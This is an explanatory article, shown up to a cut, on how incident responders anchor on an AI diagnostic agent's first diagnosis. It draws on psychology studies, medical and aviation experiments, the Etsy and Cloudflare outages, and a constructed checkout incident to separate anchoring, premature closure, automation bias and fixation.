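# Anchoring of Incident Responders on an AI System's First Diagnosis

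## What it means to anchor on an AI's first diagnosis

Incident responders anchor on an AI system's first diagnosis when they give it more weight than the evidence for it warrants. An incident is an unplanned failure that people must diagnose and fix while it is still causing harm, such as an online shop that has stopped taking payments or a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing. Responders are the people who investigate and act, such as on-call engineers, plant operators or emergency clinicians. A diagnostic agent is an AI system that reads the available data and proposes a cause. The first diagnosis is the first cause it proposes, before the responders have begun to look.

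Psychologists described anchoring decades before AI agents began diagnosing incidents, and doctors and accident researchers have their own names for similar errors. Understanding how an investigation runs without an AI system makes it easier to see where each error enters.

### From alert to repair

Investigating a software failure begins with a report that something is wrong, often an automated alert. The responder judges how serious it is (triage) and then examines the telemetry, the data that running software emits about itself. Telemetry includes metrics, which are numbers over time, such as errors per minute; logs, which record individual operations; and traces, which follow a single request through all the programs that handle it. The responder uses this data and knowledge of how the system fits together to form a hypothesis about the cause, then tests it. If the test contradicts the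 hypothesis, the responder forms another.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the company's handbook for engineers who keep its services running, gives the example of an application that cannot reach its database. Either the network between them has failed or the database is refusing connections. Logging in to the database with the application's own credentials would rule out refused connections, and a ping reply from the database server would probably rule out a network failure. A discriminating test is an observation like these, whose result is likely under one hypothesis and unlikely under its rivals. Such a test can still mislead. If a firewall admits only the application server, a ping from the engineer's own machine will fail even though the network is fine.

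The same chapter describes a real case in which a customer's application had become almost ten times slower. A developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in one type of database call, which suggested a missing index. Then the engineers found that images were loading slowly too, which a missing index could not explain because loading images didn't involve that database. The cause was a security scanner, which had triggered an old bug and left behind thousands of access records that the application had to check on every request.

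But responders often try to reduce an outage's effects, which is called mitigation, before they look for its cause. Google tells its engineers to first get the service working as well as it can, for instance by diverting traffic away from a broken cluster of machines. In *Dear researchers*, the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) says this priority distinguishes incident response from ordinary debugging. During an outage, engineers undo recent changes on much weaker evidence than they would otherwise accept. He cites an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. Before they knew what was wrong, Bluesky's engineers restored service with a workaround that one of them called "insane". In the meantime, the company had wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page because someone had seen packets going missing on the way to the data centre.

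Responders have good reason to suspect recent changes. According to Google's chapter, a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, and a new software release is a common disturbance. *Trade-Offs Under Pressure* (Allspaw, 2015) studied how engineers at an online marketplace handled one real outage and found that they first looked for a recent software change that matched the problem. They widened the search only when they found none, and then tended to follow whichever idea came to mind most easily. So a responder who is told that a deployment caused the outage already half expected that answer.

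### What a diagnostic agent hands over

A diagnostic agent does much of this reading and testing itself. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that slows down after a routine release. The agent has to fetch the recent changes, query the logs, metrics and traces to distinguish between possible causes, propose a mitigation such as a rollback, and pass any change through safety checks. The paper ranks such systems by their authority, from an assistant that can only read and summarise to a controller that makes changes and verifies the results on its own. It found comparatively strong evidence for reading and diagnosis, but much less complete evidence for systems that act.

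*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the Amazon team behind Kiro, an AI coding product, used its own agent during an incident. An alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because answers from an AI model were stalling partway through. The agent's diagnosis was on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. In it, the agent attributed the stalls to either a software bug or capacity scaling, stated that customers were affected, ruled out the competing hypotheses and recommended a next action, with the supporting evidence attached. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis, weighed the choice it left open and typed one sentence in reply.

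Nearly all of that agent's operations (96.9%) only read data, and every claim it posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer who doubts a claim can check it. Somarouthu also describes an alarm from a week earlier that looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated serving cells. He argues that an engineer could have done the same, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. He is probably right, but this is the developer's own report about a product Amazon sells, and both investigations went well.

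The change he describes in the engineer's job matters most for anchoring. Instead of starting an investigation at 2:33, the engineer reviews a finished one at 2:46, and so sees a conclusion first rather than a graph. Some vendors want to go further. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the company NeuBird now has its agent act as incident commander and call in humans when their judgement is needed, though this is the vendor's description of its own launch.

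Hochstein is less enthusiastic about these tools in general. He considers an agent's diagnosis one more signal among many ambiguous ones, sometimes right and sometimes far off, with little in the output to indicate which.

### A constructed incident

The incident below is constructed. No company suffered it, and its only purpose is to give the definitions something to bite on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
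| 01:55 | Checkout errors begin at an online shop, all of them in one of its three zones |
| 01:58 | A deployment puts new checkout code into all three zones |
| 02:14 | The agent's first diagnosis: the deployment has exhausted the database connection pool. Stated confidence 80%. Advice: roll back |
| 02:34 | A rollback begun at 02:14 is complete, and the errors continue |

The true cause is a network fault in one zone, a group of data centres with its own power and network. Requests there hang while holding connections from the connection pool, a limited stock of open lines to the database that the checkout servers borrow and return. Soon no connections are left for new customers. The agent correctly identifies that the pool is exhausted but mistakes the cause. Faulty new code that fails to return connections would produce the same symptom, so the diagnosis looks reasonable.

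The errors began three minutes before the deployment, and they stayed in one zone although the new code went to all three. Both facts are evidence against the AI's diagnosis, and both are in the telemetry by 02:14. A responder who follows the AI's advice anyway loses 20 minutes, while moving traffic out of the faulty zone would have helped at once.

### Anchoring

The term "anchoring" comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value, and they adjust too little. In the best-known demonstration, a wheel of fortune produced a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was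 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

People can anchor on their own initial estimates. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence written from 1 upwards and 2,250 among those who saw it from 8 downwards. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated too little from there. Incident responders can likewise anchor on their own first hunch, even without an AI system.

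Anchoring here means giving an early piece of information more weight in the final judgement than its evidential value warrants. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the number on the wheel carried no information about African countries, so any movement towards it was an error. A competent agent's diagnosis does carry information, and a responder *should* move towards it. Calling a responder anchored therefore requires some idea of how much weight the diagnosis warranted.

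In the checkout incident, the agent's 80% confidence means odds of 4 to 1 that the deployment is the cause. Suppose that errors starting before the deployment are ten times as likely if something else is the cause, and that errors in a single zone are five times as likely. (The first ratio is not infinite because clocks disagree and any large service always has a few stray errors.) By Bayes' rule, we divide the odds by ten and by five, which leaves 4 to 50, or a probability of roughly 7%. The ratios are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the two facts are independent evidence and the agent had not already allowed for them. But a responder who has seen both facts and still thinks the deployment is probably the cause has given the first diagnosis far too much weight.

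### Stopping early, deferring to the machine, refusing to revise

By contrast, a responder who has opened no graphs yet at 02:14 is right to be 80% confident in the diagnosis, if the agent's confidence figures are reliable. The responder's mistake would be premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis and ending the search before gathering the evidence that could overturn it. This is a mistake even when the diagnosis is true. In the checkout incident, the responder would make it by starting the rollback without checking when the errors began.

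Anchoring makes premature closure more likely, since someone who is overconfident in an early answer sees little reason to keep looking. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that closure results from physicians' confidence in an early, biased hypothesis and is not itself a bias. Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, offer some support for the link. They reviewed 70 simulated emergencies handled by doctors in their first year after graduation and scored anchoring in 76% of sessions and premature closure in 79%. The two errors occurred together more often than chance would explain, and anchored doctors reached the diagnosis later. How much later is unclear, because the printed estimate lies outside its own confidence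 interval. The same two assessors also scored both errors from the same videos using overlapping definitions, which would make the two scores agree more often regardless of how the doctors reasoned. The doctors found the right diagnosis in about 85% of sessions, so these errors often did no visible harm to the final answer.

Closure does not need anchoring, however. A responder with three other alarms ringing may stop at a diagnosis they hold with perfectly sensible doubt.

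Automation bias concerns advice that comes from a machine. People follow it instead of searching and checking for themselves, and so make errors they would otherwise avoid. These can be errors of commission, such as rolling back a harmless deployment because the agent advised it, or errors of omission, such as never opening the network dashboard because the agent's brief did not mention the network. According to the abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, both experts and novices show the bias, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

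When an agent gives the first diagnosis, anchoring and automation bias usually occur together, because the advice is both early and from a machine. But either can occur without the other. A responder who investigates for half an hour, correctly suspects the network, and then drops that idea when a late message from the agent names the deployment as the cause shows automation bias without anchoring. A team that clings to a colleague's opening guess is anchored, with no automation involved. So showing the agent's diagnosis later may weaken an anchor, but by itself it does nothing for a responder who would defer to the agent whenever the diagnosis arrived.

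Fixation, which comes last in time, is the failure to revise a diagnosis when new evidence contradicts it. *Behind Human Error*, a book on how people perform in complex, hazardous work, stresses that the initial assessment in such cases tends to be reasonable given the partial information then available, but is not revised as the situation changes. The book calls a case fixation only when the behaviour persists over time and there were cues that could have prompted a revision. It warns that hindsight makes such cues look more obvious than they were. It also describes this pattern in the operating teams at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

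At 02:34 the checkout responder can easily see that the old code is back and customers still cannot pay. A responder who had only stopped searching too early can recover at this point, because the failed rollback gives them a reason to search again. A fixated responder decides that the rollback must have missed some servers and runs it again. *Behind Human Error* calls this pattern "this and nothing else" and notes that people caught in it often see clearly that their action is not working.

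### When relying on the agent is right

Acting on an agent's diagnosis can still be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman called the mental shortcuts they studied usually effective, and responders still suspect the latest deployment because it is so often the cause. An agent that has searched more logs in ten minutes than a person could in an hour may well deserve more trust than the person's own first guess. Waiting for certainty can also do harm by prolonging the outage.

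*Behind Human Error* asked, years before language models, how much evidence that the machine is wrong would justify overriding it. Part of the answer depends on how long it takes to check. Suppose that diagnoses like the one at 02:14 are right 80% of the time, that a wrong one wastes 20 minutes, and that comparing the start of the errors with the time of the deployment takes one minute and always exposes the mistake. Acting without the check wastes four minutes per incident on average, while the check takes one. The two are equal when the agent is right 95% of the time. Above that, a lone responder who rolls back without checking saves time on average, and it would be odd to call that a bias. If a second responder is free to look at the graphs while the rollback runs, the check delays nothing, and there is little excuse for skipping it.

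## How an early hypothesis narrows an investigation

Responders can lose time pursuing an early hypothesis even when no AI system is involved. Suppose the shop in the checkout incident has no diagnostic agent. At 02:14 the on-call engineer sees that customers cannot pay and that new code went out at 01:58, and suspects the deployment.

An engineer has to start with some hypothesis, because without one they would not know which of hundreds of graphs to open. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that doctors form one or a few hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and that these guide what they ask next. The suspicion at 02:14 is also a good one, given how often deployments cause outages, but problems start with how the engineer uses it.

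### From a hunch to a settled fact

The engineer first checks the list of code changes, the error messages from the new version, and the connection pool, because a bad deployment would leave traces there. The new code went to all three zones, so someone who suspects the code has no particular reason to compare the zones. The engineer therefore doesn't open the graph of errors by zone, which would have been the most useful one that night.

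*Behind Human Error* describes doctors passing over the true cause in much the same way during heart surgery. A pump for a drug that lowers blood pressure sounded an alarm because nothing was flowing, and one of the doctors found a closed valve and opened it. The doctors did not know that the pump had been assembled incorrectly. Once the valve was open, this mistake let the drug run freely, and the patient's blood pressure fell. They switched the pump off, but the drug kept flowing. When they searched for the cause of the low pressure, they saw that the pump was off and looked elsewhere. They turned their attention to the drug bags only when they went to hang another one on the same stand. The patient came to no lasting harm because the doctors had treated the low pressure correctly without knowing its cause.

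The shop's engineer finds the connection pool exhausted, which fits a network fault as well as it fits faulty code. An engineer who already suspects the deployment will tend to count it as confirmation. Psychologists call this predecisional information distortion, and *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2016) explains how to measure it. A doctor reads three findings that favour one diagnosis, say heart failure over chronic lung disease. The doctor then reads four or five findings that support both diagnoses equally and rates which diagnosis each one favours. A separate group of doctors, whom the researchers keep from forming a favourite, rate the same findings. The distortion is the difference between the two sets of ratings. Studies have found it in many kinds of choice, even when people could earn money by being accurate.

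Nurek and Kostopoulou also had 50 family doctors think aloud during the task, half of them using one rating scale for both diagnoses and half using a separate scale for each. Both groups commented in favour of the leading diagnosis about equally often. How often they commented against the other diagnosis depended on the scale, so part of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. Some researchers would call this kind of biased interpretation confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* separates the two, reserving "anchoring" for the excessive weight people give the starting point itself. The two are hard to tell apart in a live incident.

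By now the engineer feels fairly sure, and another test seems less worth the time. Kourtidis and colleagues measured such certainty in British family doctors. In the first of three experiments, 194 doctors read a short description of a patient, named a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. Then they read further findings that fitted the diagnosis but could also suggest others. The odds that a doctor changed the diagnosis were about a fifth lower for each extra point of initial certainty. Across the experiments, doctors who were surer of their first diagnosis searched less and judged new findings with more bias. However, the researchers didn't assign certainty at random, and a doctor may be certain for good reasons.

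These losses compound. Suppose the engineer starts out 80% sure that the deployment caused the incident, which is odds of 4 to 1. With the invented ratios from before, the early errors and the single zone should together cut that to about 7%. But the engineer blames the early errors mostly on a badly set clock, so only halves the odds, and never opens the zone graph. That leaves odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and a rollback still seems the obvious choice.

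At 02:20 a second engineer joins, asks what is going on, and is told, "Bad deploy, rolling back." The reply leaves out the 20% chance that the diagnosis is wrong and the fact that nobody has compared the zones. Support staff tell customers about a faulty update, and nobody wakes the network specialist. In a real incident, Bluesky presented a guess to the public as a finding when it wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page.

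The experimental evidence for this spread through a team is weaker than the evidence for slanted reading. *The impact of the framing effect on performance*, a randomised trial in a simulated anaesthetic emergency, tested something close to it by varying how doctors heard about the patient at handover. The framing did not affect how long they took to reach the correct diagnosis. There is little other research. Awanzo and Thompson (2025), in *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, searched the literature on critical care inside and outside hospitals and found 16 relevant articles. Nine were original research, and only three reported on anchoring.

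Extra responders can also help break a fixation. *Behind Human Error* reports that this usually takes someone with a fresh point of view, and *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management*, a reliability engineer's blog post, gives fixation as one reason for having several responders on an incident. The second engineer at 02:20 could have brought a fresh point of view, but started from the first engineer's conclusion.

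### A misleading clue, early or late

Al Essa and colleagues tried to determine whether a misleading clue causes wrong diagnoses by making students end their search too soon. A student might accept the diagnosis the clue suggests and pay less attention to everything afterwards, which would reduce the time spent on the case. Alternatively, the clue might introduce a rival to the true diagnosis, and the student would need more time to weigh it.

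Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates each diagnosed 12 written cases based on real patients. For each student, four cases contained no misleading clue, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. In one case, a man with cirrhosis mentions an operation for prostate cancer five years ago, which wrongly suggests that the cancer has returned. The students read the history, the physical examination and the laboratory results on separate screens, and software recorded how long they spent on each.

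| Misleading clue | Accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that matched the clue | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |

Accuracy here includes half marks for partly correct answers. Only the early clue shortened reading time by a statistically significant amount. The reduction was small, about 8 seconds out of 73 on a 150-word case, and was largest on the physical examination screen, after the students had read the clue. If the clue had made students weigh two diagnoses against each other, they should have read more slowly, but they did not. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that researchers can observe early closure directly instead of inferring it from wrong answers.

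The experiment is less clear about whether an early clue does more damage than a late one. Accuracy was 11% with the early clue and 17% with the late one, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the two versions produced almost the same share of errors that matched the clue. Faster reading also does not prove closure, as acknowledged in the paper, because students may have kept searching, but only for support for the diagnosis they already had. They were also instructed to work as quickly as possible because "the first impression is often correct", which comes close to encouraging them to stop early. On-call engineers work under similar pressure, but that does not mean the effect would be the same size for them.

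The reason the students were so easily misled is disputed. Al Essa and colleagues attribute it to missing knowledge. They say that in other studies, misleading clues had no effect on doctors who knew which findings distinguish the look-alike diseases. Their own figures fit that explanation, since the students didn't know the diseases well. Even with no misleading clue, the students scored only 27%, and another 13% of their answers were clue-matching errors, which leaves roughly 60% wrong for some other reason.

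Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, agrees that premature closure is a convenient label for how someone arrives at a wrong diagnosis, not the cause of it. He also doubts that the students were biased at all. The researchers knew the clue was misleading because they had planted it, but to a student it was one more fact about the patient. A past cancer makes a recurrence more likely, so a calculation using Bayes' rule would also shift towards that diagnosis. Norman used an AI model to simulate such a calculation for the cirrhosis case and reports that it did. The calculation would give the same answer wherever the clue appeared in the text, but he points out that the students' results differed little by position either.

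He is right that the clue justified some change of opinion, but one worked case can't establish that accuracy should have fallen from 27% to 11%. The shorter reading time is harder to judge. Skimming the rest is sensible for someone with good reason to be confident, but students who were wrong about nine times in ten after an early clue had no such reason.

Norman also cites research in which reviewers disagreed about which biases were present in a case. That is a reason for caution about figures such as the 76% of simulated emergencies in which Prakash and colleagues judged that anchoring had occurred.

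Whether a lack of knowledge causes these errors matters in practice, because teaching people more only helps if it does. *Behind Human Error* rejects the knowledge explanation for what it calls garden-path problems, in which strong early cues suggest a plausible wrong answer and weaker, later cues suggest the right one. It attributes these errors to a way of working that usually succeeds but does not suit the problem at hand. *Anesthesiologists' management of simulated critical incidents* gives some support to both explanations. All the experienced anaesthetists recognised a breathing tube in the wrong place, while two trainees misread the sign of it, which suggests that knowledge helped. Yet 63% of the participants fixated or failed to revise a plan when the signs contradicted it, and even people with years of experience made serious errors.

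The checkout engineer could fail by not knowing that a leak in the new code should appear in every zone, or by knowing this but never opening the graph. A training course might help with the first failure.

### Thirty-nine trainees and a blocked tube

Investigators can miss a cause even when they don't stop too early. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) builds on Rudolph's earlier observations of 39 anaesthesia trainees in a simulated operating theatre. The three published their theory the following year as *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*. The patient, a computer-controlled mannequin, represented a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen began to fall because mucus had partly blocked her breathing tube, letting some air through but not enough to keep her alive. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung and too little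 muscle relaxant were all plausible explanations, but there was evidence against each.

Rudolph recorded the trainees' spoken diagnoses, tests and treatments, went through the videos with them afterwards, and sorted them into four groups.

| Pattern | Trainees | Diagnoses considered (average) | Treatment steps per diagnosis (average) | Fixed the breathing problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
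| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

Nine of the 39 trainees reached the correct diagnosis, and seven fixed the problem. The fixated trainees returned to their favourite diagnosis ten times on average, nearly twice as often as the adaptive ones, and tended to repeat the same step instead of moving on. The largest group failed in the opposite way, by vagabonding, which means jumping from one plausible diagnosis to another without carrying out enough steps to rule any of them out. These trainees considered more diagnoses than the successful ones did, so having more ideas would not have helped them.

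Morrison and colleagues then built a computer model in which one mechanism can produce both failures. The simulated doctor has a leading diagnosis, with a plausibility between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. Treating and testing the patient gradually produces evidence for or against it. The more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new evidence, so once its plausibility starts to rise, it tends to keep rising. Meanwhile, an alternative becomes more plausible as the patient fails to improve. If it overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches and begins the steps for the new one.

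Evidence takes time to arrive, so confidence in each diagnosis can grow before there is much to contradict it. The paper calls this a honeymoon period. In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses are wrong and the fourth is right. The modellers varied only how sharply growing confidence reduced the weight the simulated doctor gave to new evidence. When the reduction was strong, the doctor settled on the first wrong diagnosis and never abandoned it. When it was weak, the doctor rejected the wrong diagnoses quickly but also dropped the right one before the tests had time to confirm it. When it was intermediate, the doctor worked through the three wrong diagnoses and stayed with the fourth.

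Some reluctance to abandon a hypothesis is useful because it leaves time to test it. An engineer who suspects the deployment, then the database, then the payment provider, and finishes no test on any of them, can lose as much time as one who runs the same rollback twice. Acting faster also helps. In a simulation of medical diagnosis, a doctor who kept switching between diagnoses was able to keep the correct one when made to act faster, because the evidence for it arrived soon enough.

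The model was built to reproduce the patterns in Rudolph's data, so it shows that a single mechanism could produce them, but not that it did. The sorting of the trainees is also partly circular, because they were classed as adaptive partly for carrying treatment through several steps, which was also how they would clear the tube.

*Behind Human Error* sets out three patterns of fixation that De Keyser and Woods described in 1990. The engineer who repeats the failed rollback is an example of "this and nothing else". In "everything but that", people seem to have many hypotheses but never consider the correct one, and their actions look incoherent as they jump between them. This resembles vagabonding, except that a vagabond may consider the correct hypothesis and discard it. In "everything is O.K.", people explain away signs that something is wrong. The checkout engineer would be doing this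 if they decided at 02:34 that the remaining errors were just a backlog of old requests clearing.

The book says that some contradictory signs are false alarms, which a good investigator has to ignore. It also says that researchers have hardly studied how people balance the need to revise their picture of a problem against the need to keep it coherent.

### Two web outages

On 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, the online marketplace Etsy stopped showing customers a personalised homepage and fell back to a generic one. Eight engineers investigated. Their early ideas were wrong, but they still found the cause within about half an hour. Allspaw reconstructed what they did from chat transcripts, records of the graphs they opened, the times of code changes, and interviews.

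The first reports came in at 1:06 in the afternoon. By 1:18 someone had noticed that the request to fill the sidebar on Etsy's homepage had become very slow, and a minute later the team was discussing whether to switch the sidebar off. At 1:24 they were considering whether a "featured shop" was to blame. At 1:32 they narrowed the errors down to requests for a single shop, which had closed. At 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to the shop, and they began to suspect the part of the sidebar that displayed blog posts. The system did not cache error responses, so every visit to the homepage repeated the failed request for the closed shop. The engineers took the post down.

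The responders voiced five hypotheses, and someone checked each one against the data. These checks probably made more difference than the quality of the first guess. The "featured shop" hypothesis was wrong about which part of the page had failed, but it led the responders to look at shops, where the fault was. This was one outage, in a team whose members checked one another's code changes as they went, so it shows that narrowing can work but not how often it does.

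The response to Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 went less smoothly. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, so its failures affect many sites at once. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. At 11:05 UTC, its engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that the company's bot-detection software loads. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

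The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept failing and recovering, which Cloudflare calls very unusual for an internal error. This happened because the system regenerated the file every five minutes, but only the parts of the database that had already received the change produced a bad copy. Cloudflare's public status page then went down too. That page runs entirely outside Cloudflare's network, so an internal fault should not have affected it, but an attacker might have hit both. In the incident chat, people worried that a recent run of very large attacks was continuing.

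The status page had failed by coincidence, but the engineers interpreted the failure reasonably. Given what they knew, the page was much more likely to fail during an attack than during an internal fault, and Norman's Bayesian machine would also have shifted toward an attack. This looks more like a garden path, where early evidence points to the wrong explanation, than careless reasoning.

Cloudflare's published timeline does not show that the team spent hours chasing an attacker, although the main impact ended only at 14:30. From 11:32 to 13:05, the team worked on errors in Workers KV, a data storage service that other Cloudflare products rely on, which at first looked like the source of the trouble. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts to bring it back to normal. At 13:05 they found a way to route it around the failing software, which reduced the damage, and by 13:37 they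 were confident that the bot-detection file was the trigger. Cloudflare does not say when anyone abandoned the attack theory, how many people held it, or what they would have done sooner without it, so we can't tell how much it delayed the recovery. The account shows a wrong first hypothesis and the reasons for it, but not that anyone fixated on it.

Knowing the cause of an outage can make it seem that responders should have looked there at once. Cloudflare's timeline begins with the 11:05 database change because that change turned out to be the cause. That morning, it was a change to permissions in a database well away from the software that was crashing, and the first errors on customer traffic came 23 minutes later. *Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, summarises experiments in which people who knew an outcome overestimated what they and others would have known beforehand,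 and even misremembered what they themselves had known. It also cites a study in which anaesthetists judged identical care to be worse when the patient had done badly.

Cloudflare's engineers could make the same errors when they describe their own incident. The screenshot of the incident chat is therefore the best evidence in the account, because people typed those messages before they knew the cause. The messages show that the engineers suspected an attack. Showing that this suspicion narrowed their search would require a record of which graphs they opened and when, like the one Allspaw pieced together for Etsy.

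## What a wrong machine diagnosis does to the people who see it

The checkout engineer in the last example arrived at the wrong idea alone, but a diagnostic agent can also supply one. To study how people respond, researchers deliberately place wrong machine diagnoses, called seeded errors, in a drill or experiment. People who see a wrong diagnosis will usually do worse than people who see a right one, if only because right advice helps. To find out whether the wrong diagnosis did harm, researchers must also compare them with people who worked on the same problem without the machine, and not every study does.

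### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, a computer that helped them change course around bad weather. The pilots' position was much like that of a responder with a diagnostic agent, although choosing a route is not diagnosis. The computer offered an answer, and the pilots could bring up the data that could expose its flaws with a few clicks.

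Ten of the pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and the arrival time. Another ten could also ask for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one. Everyone worked through the same four flights.

On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that might grow together, because it treated the weather forecast as certain. It showed this route automatically to ten pilots, and four chose it. Three of the ten who could request routes from the computer also chose it, and one of the ten who drew their own routes came up with the same one. With groups this small, the gap between one and four could easily be chance, and Layton and colleagues give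 no significance test for it.

Nine of the ten pilots who automatically received the computer's proposed route explored more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who drew their own, so those nine had not simply accepted the first route on the screen. Several of them plotted the better route, to the west of the storms, but rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on its last third. They then chose the computer's route without considering what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

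The pilots did look for alternatives, so this is not premature closure, but they held those alternatives to a test that they never applied to the computer's answer. The checkout responder could do the same. They might consider a network fault, reject it because one network graph looks normal, and go back to blaming the deployment, even though that explanation has a worse problem that nobody has looked for.

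The first flight, where all the likely routes were acceptable, gives some idea of why this happens. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took its suggestion, while only two of the ten who drew their own chose the same route. Six of those ten flew further from the storm, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Pilots who drew their own route had to choose it leg by leg. This meant zooming in on a stretch close to the storm, where they began to wonder whether the storm might move. Most of the others saw a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine.

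Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. The researchers had assigned the pilots at random, so those who drew their own routes were not more suspicious by nature. Drawing the routes put the inconvenient evidence in front of them. An agent that hands over a finished diagnosis takes some of that work away. An engineer who has to find out when the checkout errors began will probably open a graph that also clearly shows they are all in one zone.

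On the second flight, four of the ten pilots who drew their routes by hand went south around a storm and into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind. Of the 20 pilots who had more help from the computer, 19 went north. The help improved the choice on this flight, which suited the computer's program, but may have made it worse on a flight that did not.

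### Faults in a simulated life-support plant

A series of experiments in Berlin comes closer to incident response. Engineering students supervised a simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a spacecraft breathable. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, an alarm went off, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could compare the readings each student checked with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. Meanwhile, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, which kept them about as distracted as a real operator.

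*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments. In the first, 42 students diagnosed faults with an automated aid and 14 without it, after all had spent a day learning to diagnose the faults by hand. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right and the next was wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students with the aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it identified the same fault correctly. Because the fault was easy for people who saw no diagnosis, the result is unusually clear evidence that the wrong diagnosis did harm.

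Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace.

Manzey and colleagues ran the second experiment, with 88 students, partly to find out what had happened in those cases. They stopped the simulation just after each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report the readings correctly. Three said nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the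 aid but accepted its diagnosis anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

The researchers describe this as looking but not seeing. Some of it may be faulty memory, since a student who has just accepted a diagnosis could infer from it what the reading must have been. Either way, anchoring in the strict sense explains few of these errors, because in most cases the students never took in the contrary evidence. Eleven people is a small number to generalise from, but the finding matters for anyone who audits incidents, because a log showing that an engineer opened the right graph does not establish that they noticed what was on it.

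In the same data, students with the aid identified nearly 100% of faults correctly when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Students without it identified about 91%. At these rates, each percentage point of wrong diagnoses lowers accuracy by about 0.43 points, so the aid's nine-point advantage disappears when it is wrong about 21% of the time. This estimate assumes that students would follow wrong diagnoses from a worse aid just as often, though they would probably check it more. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is rarely true in an emergency.

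Students checked less when checking took more effort. They opened about 98% of the necessary readings for faults that two readings could settle. The hardest faults also required an active test, in which students changed something in the plant and watched the effect, and for these they completed 91% of the steps. Students whose aid would carry out the repair itself skipped the most steps on these faults, usually the active test. For an on-call engineer, the equivalent test might be diverting a little traffic away from one zone to see whether the errors stop there.

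Diagnostic agents often recommend an action too, and it is unclear whether the recommendation makes a wrong diagnosis more dangerous. In the first experiment, six of 14 students followed the wrong diagnosis when the aid gave only a diagnosis, seven of 14 when it also listed what to do, and five of 14 when it would carry out the steps once they agreed. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference. Manzey and colleagues also cite an earlier study of pilots dealing with icing, in which wrong information did more damage when the aid recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was.

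### Meeting a failure in training

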